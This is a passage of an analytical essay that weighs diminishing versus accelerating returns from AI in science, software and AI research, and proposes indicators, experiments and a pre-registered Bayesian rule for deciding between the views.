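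Real biomedical projects resemble the middle and bottom rows. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) gives timelines from a survey of experts. In one project, running experiments and getting the results published took 41% of the time. In another, those stages plus getting permits took 61%. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the first project would finish 2.1 times as fast and the second 1.5 times.

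That is higher than Blekhman's estimate in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, which counts only reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses. If these take 5% of a project, even speeding them up a hundredfold saves less than 5% of the project's time. The higher figures are probably closer to the truth, because AI also helps with analysing data and writing up results.

Automation could also speed up the experiments. The studies collected in the biomedical paper report speedups of less than twofold to 100-fold for physical laboratory tasks. But the Stanford scientist James Zou says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

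### Ideas waiting for a test

Surveys suggest that the shift from producing to checking has begun. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data.

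Checking AI's output also uses some of the time saved. Hall reports that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, which leaves more than five. Checking answers at a desk therefore takes much too little time to cancel the benefit for most of these scientists. Laboratory work is a tighter limit, because checking a prediction in the physical sciences means doing the experiment, as Codreanu explains in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026).

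A longer backlog isn't necessarily a loss. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year may do better choosing from 100 than from 20, if somebody can tell which are promising. Codreanu thinks AI could help rank them, but the survey did not measure the quality of the ideas. About half of the scientists also said AI encouraged them towards safer projects, which would reduce the value of having more ideas.

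Self-reported figures like these can be inaccurate, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. An OpenAI survey of 251 scientists found similar results. They estimated that ChatGPT let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, but about 45% said that having to check or correct its answers limited its usefulness, according to UA.News' *More than two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT to search for ideas*.

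Office work can run into the same limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, employees' interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour their users worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now spend time building tools to keep track of agents, which the researchers call "meta-work". *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that about 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person, and that the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

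Meta-work resembles the extra layers of administration that Tainter described. But Anthropic's staff also produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person, so the added administration has not yet cancelled out the gains.

### More papers without more progress

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *How AI could slow scientific progress* that even before AI, science was producing more papers without making faster progress. The number of papers doubles every 12 years, and research spending by the seven largest funders quadrupled between 2000 and 2021, yet measures of major breakthroughs have been flat. They call this the production–progress paradox. If progress is limited by how scientists judge and absorb new ideas, using AI to write more papers would do little to speed it up.

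The evidence since then partly supports them. Castellacci and colleagues cite an analysis of 2.1 million preprints in which researchers who adopted language models posted 24–89% more papers, depending on their field and background. If the number of willing reviewers stays the same, each has more papers to read. Reviewers also have more errors to catch. An audit of medical papers found one invented reference per 277 papers in early 2026, up from one per 2,828 in 2023.

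AI may also narrow what scientists study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared papers across the natural sciences. According to Castellacci and colleagues, the analysis covered 41.3 million papers, and scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't. The range of topics shrank by 4.6%, as AI users moved towards areas with plenty of data. The threefold difference probably exaggerates the effect of AI, since productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is small by comparison, but it could matter if it continues for decades.

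One reply is that the measures of progress are doubtful. Castellacci and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether research productivity has fallen, and that the explanations critics offer have also been criticised. Measures of how "disruptive" a paper is rely on citations, which take years to accumulate, so they can't yet show what the AI systems of 2026 have contributed.

A better reply is that AI can sometimes speed up the checking of results too. In mathematics, agents produce formal proofs that a computer can check without waiting for referees. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their argument may not hold in every field and that scientists and funders could still change course. Their argument applies best to fields where experts have to judge each paper by reading it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise describes validating a coming wave of AI-generated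 ideas as the biggest question for science funders.

### Maintaining the code

AI-written code can create work long after someone approves it. *Echoes of AI* (2025), by Markus Borg and colleagues, tested this with 151 people, most of them professional developers. One group added a feature to a program, some with AI help and some without, and a second group then extended that code without AI. Using AI cut the median time for the first task by about 31%, and the second group found the AI-assisted code no harder to extend.

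Studies of whole projects have been less encouraging. Feiyang Xu and colleagues (2025) found that output in open-source projects rose after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, mainly because less experienced contributors wrote more. But core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), Hao He and colleagues compared projects that adopted Cursor, another AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. Adopters sped up sharply at first, but the speedup faded, while the complexity of their code rose by about 41% and stayed high. This complexity seems to have slowed later work, much as Tainter would predict.

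The difference between the experiment and the project studies may come from scale. One well-defined feature is easy to review, while a project receives many contributions that have to fit together. All three studies also used older tools. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* reports that the number of code changes per engineer at Anthropic rose fivefold in six months, and that researchers found no difference between human and AI code in several signs that code was later corrected or removed. These signs don't capture every aspect of quality, and much of the code is only months old. If the rate of correction stays the same, a fivefold increase in changes also means a fivefold increase in corrections.

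### Attacks, repairs and oversight

Anyone can use AI to look for software flaws, whether to fix or exploit them. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent achievements an AI effort that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them. Somebody still has to review the patches and install them on the affected machines.

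Such discoveries can cause expensive emergencies. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, issued urgent fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after AI-assisted audits. Word had leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget. Within five days, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. It added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

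Some of this repair work is temporary. The flaws in PHP existed before AI found them, and each one needs fixing only once. If defenders find old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, the work will increase for a while and then decrease. Machine-checked proofs could rule out some kinds of flaw.

Other costs could last because attackers adapt. Genewein and colleagues expect cheaper AI to lead both attackers and defenders to use far more of it, which could become the kind of arms race Tainter describes.

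Governments have also added oversight. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Britain already had an AI Security Institute, and in November its prime minister said he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The budgets of these bodies are small compared with what companies spend on AI, though companies must also pay for lawyers and testing to satisfy them. Like the officials in Tainter's farming example, these bodies may still be worth their cost.

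### Which fields fit which theory

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that fields will speed up at different rates, depending on how well they can remove validation bottlenecks. The evidence so far fits that prediction.

| Field | How people check a result | Closer fit so far |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theoretical computer science | A computer checks the proof | Kurzweil |
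| Software with a precise specification | A computer checks a proof or runs tests | Kurzweil |
| Other software | Programmers review it and maintain it for years | Mixed |
| Chemistry that robots can do | Automated laboratories run the experiment | Mixed |
| Drug development and animal biology | Laboratories and clinics run long trials | Tainter |
| Computer security | Attackers look for what defenders missed | Mixed, with a risk of Tainter's arms race |

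The first two rows fit Kurzweil's forecast of falling costs, but one year of results can't show that costs will keep falling. AI may have moved mathematics onto a new curve of returns, as coal did for English industry, and then solved the problems that were easiest for it.

The gap between fields that can check results by computer and fields that need long trials is likely to widen. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a check that needs $1,000 of computing today would cost about $4 in four years, but a trial that follows patients for two years would still take two years.

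Expensive checks would then make up a growing share of the total cost of research. Suppose a country divides its research budget equally between fields like those in the top and bottom rows of the cost example. After the tenfold improvement in production, it could get the same results for 55% of the original budget, but 83% of that money would go to the fields with expensive checks, where AI helps least.

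## Measurements that would decide between the two views

Results like those in mathematics and drug development could keep favouring Kurzweil in one field and Tainter in another for years. To decide between the two accounts, researchers need measurements for which the accounts predict different numbers.

Tainter's account implies that AI's help with AI research is too weak to replace growth in money, staff and chips, so progress slows when those inputs grow more slowly. Kurzweil's account implies that progress keeps speeding up even after the inputs level off. A third possibility is a burst, in which AI speeds up research for a few years until it has made the improvements it can, and the pace then falls back to roughly what it was.

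A burst of software progress could be very large even if computing power eventually limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which extra researchers only partly make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments (an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83). In this formula, with the supply of chips fixed, even an unlimited number of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Progress would accelerate much as Kurzweil predicts until it neared that limit.

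Anthropic's recent speedup may itself be a burst. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's trend was roughly straight before and after its break. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's break, so Anthropic's could also have come from reasoning models, a year later. METR, which saw Anthropic's unpublished data, attributes most of the present speedup to AI. But its estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup varies from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and drops to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If either company's pace doubled again within two years, without a new training method as important as reasoning,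 a burst would be a much less convincing explanation.

### Seven indicators

| Indicator | Tainter | Kurzweil | Burst | Who has the data | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r with compute held fixed | Stays below 1 | Stays above 1 | Above 1, then below | AI companies | Methods that pay off only in larger runs; research borrowed from outside |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | Stays below about 15% | Passes 15% and stays there | Passes 15%, then drops back | AI companies | Staff estimates of their own productivity |
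| Pace of progress after chip growth slows | Slows in proportion within a few years | Holds or speeds up | Holds, then slows | AI companies, METR, Epoch AI | Saved-up research; chips moved from customers to research |
| ECI points per inflation-adjusted dollar and per unit of energy | Keep falling | Rise, even on a flat budget | Rise, then fall | AI companies | Cheaper or more efficient chips |
| r for AI chips | Falls below 1 | Stays above 1 | Rises while AI finds better designs, then falls | Chip companies | Profit margins; the cost of factories |
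| Cost per verified result in science | Falls only where computers do the checking | Falls in laboratory fields too | Falls, then levels off | Research funders | Choosing easy problems; leaving out failures |
| Productivity growth across the economy | Stays near its usual rate | Rises and keeps rising | Rises for some years, as in the 1990s | Government statisticians | Booms and recessions |

Holding compute fixed requires two corrections to r. Davidson's correction removes the gains from using new methods in larger training runs, and the second accounts for a fixed supply of chips for experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold. They give staff one-third of the weight and compute two-thirds, so research effort grew about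 3.2-fold a year. With efficiency tripling each year, r is just under 1. But if the supply of chips stopped growing, AI could increase only the labour part of research effort. Multiplying r by labour's one-third weight gives about 0.3, which is the figure to compare with the threshold of 1. The same correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r below 1, including those that start above it.

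They also warn that research effort is easy to miscount. Language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers, which came from computer vision research. A count of only language researchers leaves that work out. Academic research probably grows more slowly than research inside AI companies, so including it would raise r.

The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with falling returns if spending rose enough. If a company's models went from gaining 10 ECI points a year to 19 while its spending tripled after inflation, it would get 37% fewer points per dollar.

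To measure the cost per verified result, a funder could draw 100 open questions at random each year from a list that experts had compiled in advance, and record all spending on them, including failed attempts and checking. This would prevent researchers from lowering the average cost by choosing the easiest questions.

### Readings that fit every view

Many popular indicators would look much the same whichever account is right. Tainter and Kurzweil would both expect benchmark scores to rise, though Tainter would expect the gains to come at a growing cost. Suppose Tainter's account gives a 90% chance that the best scores will rise next year, and Kurzweil's gives 99%. Someone who gave Kurzweil's account a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 52% after seeing a rise.

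Rising spending also fits both views, since Tainter expects people to pay more for each further advance and Kurzweil expects success to attract money. Staff numbers are ambiguous too. Fewer researchers could mean that AI has replaced some of them, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that people may become more valuable until AI can do the whole job, so companies may first hire more of them.

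Lines of code measure activity. A reader commenting on Kwa's argument about Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output says that teams can now test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Code output would rise under all three forecasts, so a rise alone would not decide between them.

A smooth exponential curve does not decide between the two views, because it doesn't show how much effort went into the growth and can be the early part of an S-curve.

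### When an S-curve leaves the exponential

Suppose one technology doubles every year without limit, and another starts at the same level and pace but has a ceiling of 100:

exponential: y = 2^t

S-curve: y = 100 × 2^t / (99 + 2^t)

| Year (t) | Exponential | S-curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7% |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 | 13% |
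| 5 | 32 | 24.4 | 24% |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 | 39% |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 | 72% |

If measurements can be off by 20%, nobody can reliably tell the exponential from the S-curve in the first four years. Extending the exponential from year 4 gives 256 in year 8, more than three times what the S-curve reaches.

The percentage gap nearly equals the percentage of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached. A 20% error can therefore hide a ceiling until progress is about a fifth of the way to it. If the ceiling were 1,000, the gap would reach 20% in about year 8 instead of late in year 5.

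More measurements help only if their errors are independent. Averaging twelve independent benchmarks would cut the error to about 6% and make the gap detectable around year 3. But most AI benchmarks share a bias towards programming and mathematics, which averaging does not remove.

### Experiments on labour and compute

Experimenters can get an answer sooner by changing the inputs directly instead of waiting for the trend to change. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour.

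A company could divide its teams into four groups, one with ordinary resources, one with extra labour, one with extra compute, and one with both. If the gain from both together is greater than the gain from extra labour multiplied by the gain from extra compute, then labour and compute are complements, and a shortage of chips would eventually limit automated research.

The budgets have to differ a lot for this to work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and labour and compute equally important at the start, doubling either one raises output 1.33-fold and doubling both raises it twofold. The two separate gains multiply to 1.78, which is hard to distinguish from 2. If luck and skill typically make one team's results differ from the average by a factor of about 1.65, the company would need nearly 300 teams in each group. With tenfold increases, the separate gains multiply to 3.3 and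 the combined gain is 10, so about four teams in each group would be enough.

Hiring ten times as many people for a trial would be very expensive, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could use AI agents as the extra labour. The result would then apply to agents of that ability, which is what matters for automated research. They also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would cost almost nothing, but the answers would have the same weaknesses as other staff estimates.

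A company could measure the research effort gained per ECI point by randomly assigning projects an older or a newer model. If the models are four points apart, the newer one would have to raise research output by about 75% to reach the threshold of 15% per point. The 9% per point implied by Anthropic's staff survey would correspond to a 41% increase. METR (2026) warns that accurate experiments on researchers' productivity are very difficult. Comparing two models removes one obstacle, because nobody has to work without AI.

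Retraining with old methods would show how much of past progress depended on larger training runs. A laboratory could train models with the methods of 2022, 2024 and 2026, each at 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 operations, using both old and new training text. Ho and Whitfill particularly want to know how much data contributed, because they would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely if better data explained most of the progress. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's B200 chips, a run of 10^23 operations takes about 30,000 chip-hours, or $90,000 at $3 an hour, which a well-funded university could afford. A run of 10^25 would cost about $9 million, and only a few companies could repeat the test at the scale of today's largest models.

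One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubts that such experiments would add much to existing machine-learning research, and would rather study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data. Studying these obstacles may show when AI can do the research, while the experiments measure how much progress the extra research would bring.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty. Researchers have looked for methods that work well in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing for years, they might turn to methods that make better use of small runs. A short experiment would miss this change and could overstate the limit set by chips.

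### If chip growth slows

A shortage of money or electricity could provide a natural experiment. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition has little to do with how good a company's researchers are, so comparing companies that lost sites with companies that did not is fairer than comparing rich companies with poor ones. This holds only if the companies that lost sites could not rent chips elsewhere.

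According to the loop calculation, if the loop's strength is constant and below 1, progress eventually settles at a pace proportional to the growth of outside inputs. Halving that growth would eventually halve the pace, whether the strength is 0.1 or 0.9. If the strength is above 1, the pace keeps rising even if that growth slows.

The slowdown in efficiency growth takes time to appear. Suppose the strength is 0.5, λ and β are both 1, and algorithmic efficiency triples every year until the growth of outside inputs halves. Efficiency's growth rate is then 19% lower after one year, 30% lower after two and 36% lower after three. One year of fast efficiency growth after a fall in chip purchases would therefore be weak evidence for Kurzweil. It could also come from research that a company had saved up, which is how gw explains the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

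AI companies might also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI for common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Slower progress under such limits would not be evidence of diminishing returns.

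### What companies have published

Most of these tests need figures that only AI companies have. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of automated AI research. Four of them are directly relevant to returns: how much the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year, how many researchers there are, how compute is divided among research activities, and what share of research spending goes to compute. Chan and colleagues consider the last three relatively easy for companies to track.

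Some of these figures would reveal a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Such totals would be enough to estimate an average r without showing what each company had found.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues named the three largest gaps in the data. Outsiders do not know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI models, or what share of technical advances AI produces.

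Companies have published a good deal since the spring, but little of it fills those gaps. OpenAI has released its loss curve, the growth in the computing power it devotes to coding agents, and its agents' success rates on research tasks of different lengths. Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December, but neither company's curve reflects reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has also reported on its staff's productivity and on how much of its development work AI does. In the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, the company estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, according to Infobae. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish promised in November that the company would share its own analysis, ETV Bharat reports.

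Even simple surveys need outside checks. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". One answer can matter in a small survey, and publishing the raw counts would let readers find such mistakes themselves.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said what measurement would lead it to limit automated research, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Without a threshold set in advance, people can interpret almost any new figure as support for what they already believe.

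### A rule fixed in advance

A reader can avoid this by writing down now which results would count. The rule below covers 2027 to 2029. It requires estimates of loop strength from at least two independent groups. It also requires that outside inputs, such as staff and chips, have grown at no more than half their earlier rate for two years. All the percentages are illustrative. The last column assumes the reader starts by giving each of the three forecasts a one-third chance.

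| Reading by the end of 2029 | Chance if Tainter is right | Chance if Kurzweil is right | Chance if there is a burst | New belief (Tainter / Kurzweil / burst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop strength stays above 1, and progress holds its pace or speeds up | 5% | 70% | 10% | 6% / 82% / 12% |
| Progress speeds up by half or more, then returns to near its old pace, with loop strength below 1 at the end | 20% | 5% | 55% | 25% / 6% / 69% |
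| Loop strength stays below 1, and progress slows along with the inputs | 55% | 5% | 15% | 73% / 7% / 20% |
| Anything else | 20% | 20% | 20% | No change |

Each forecast's share is its chance of producing the reading divided by the sum of the three chances. In the first row, Kurzweil's share is 70 / (5 + 70 + 10), or 82%.

Readers with different starting beliefs would first multiply each chance by its starting probability. Someone who gives Kurzweil's forecast a 10% chance at the start, and the other two 45% each, would move to 51% for Kurzweil's after the first reading. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. That speedup would not require AI to sustain the acceleration by itself, and both estimates predate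 the progress of 2026.

If outside inputs have not slowed enough by the end of 2029, the rule should not be applied until they have. Years in which companies hold back their models should not count.

AI's effect on society needs a separate rule, because AI research could accelerate while other problems remain as expensive to solve as before. Two results would matter by the end of 2031: the cost per verified result in laboratory fields halves, and US productivity growth averages at least one percentage point more than it did in the ten years before 2026. The probabilities are again illustrative, and the reader starts at 50% for the view that AI is making society's problems much cheaper to solve.

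| Result by the end of 2031 | Chance if AI makes problems much cheaper to solve | Chance if it does not | New belief that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| One | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| Neither | 30% | 80% | 27% |

If neither result appears within five years, the belief falls to 27% rather than close to zero, because that may be too short a time, as it was for electricity in factories.
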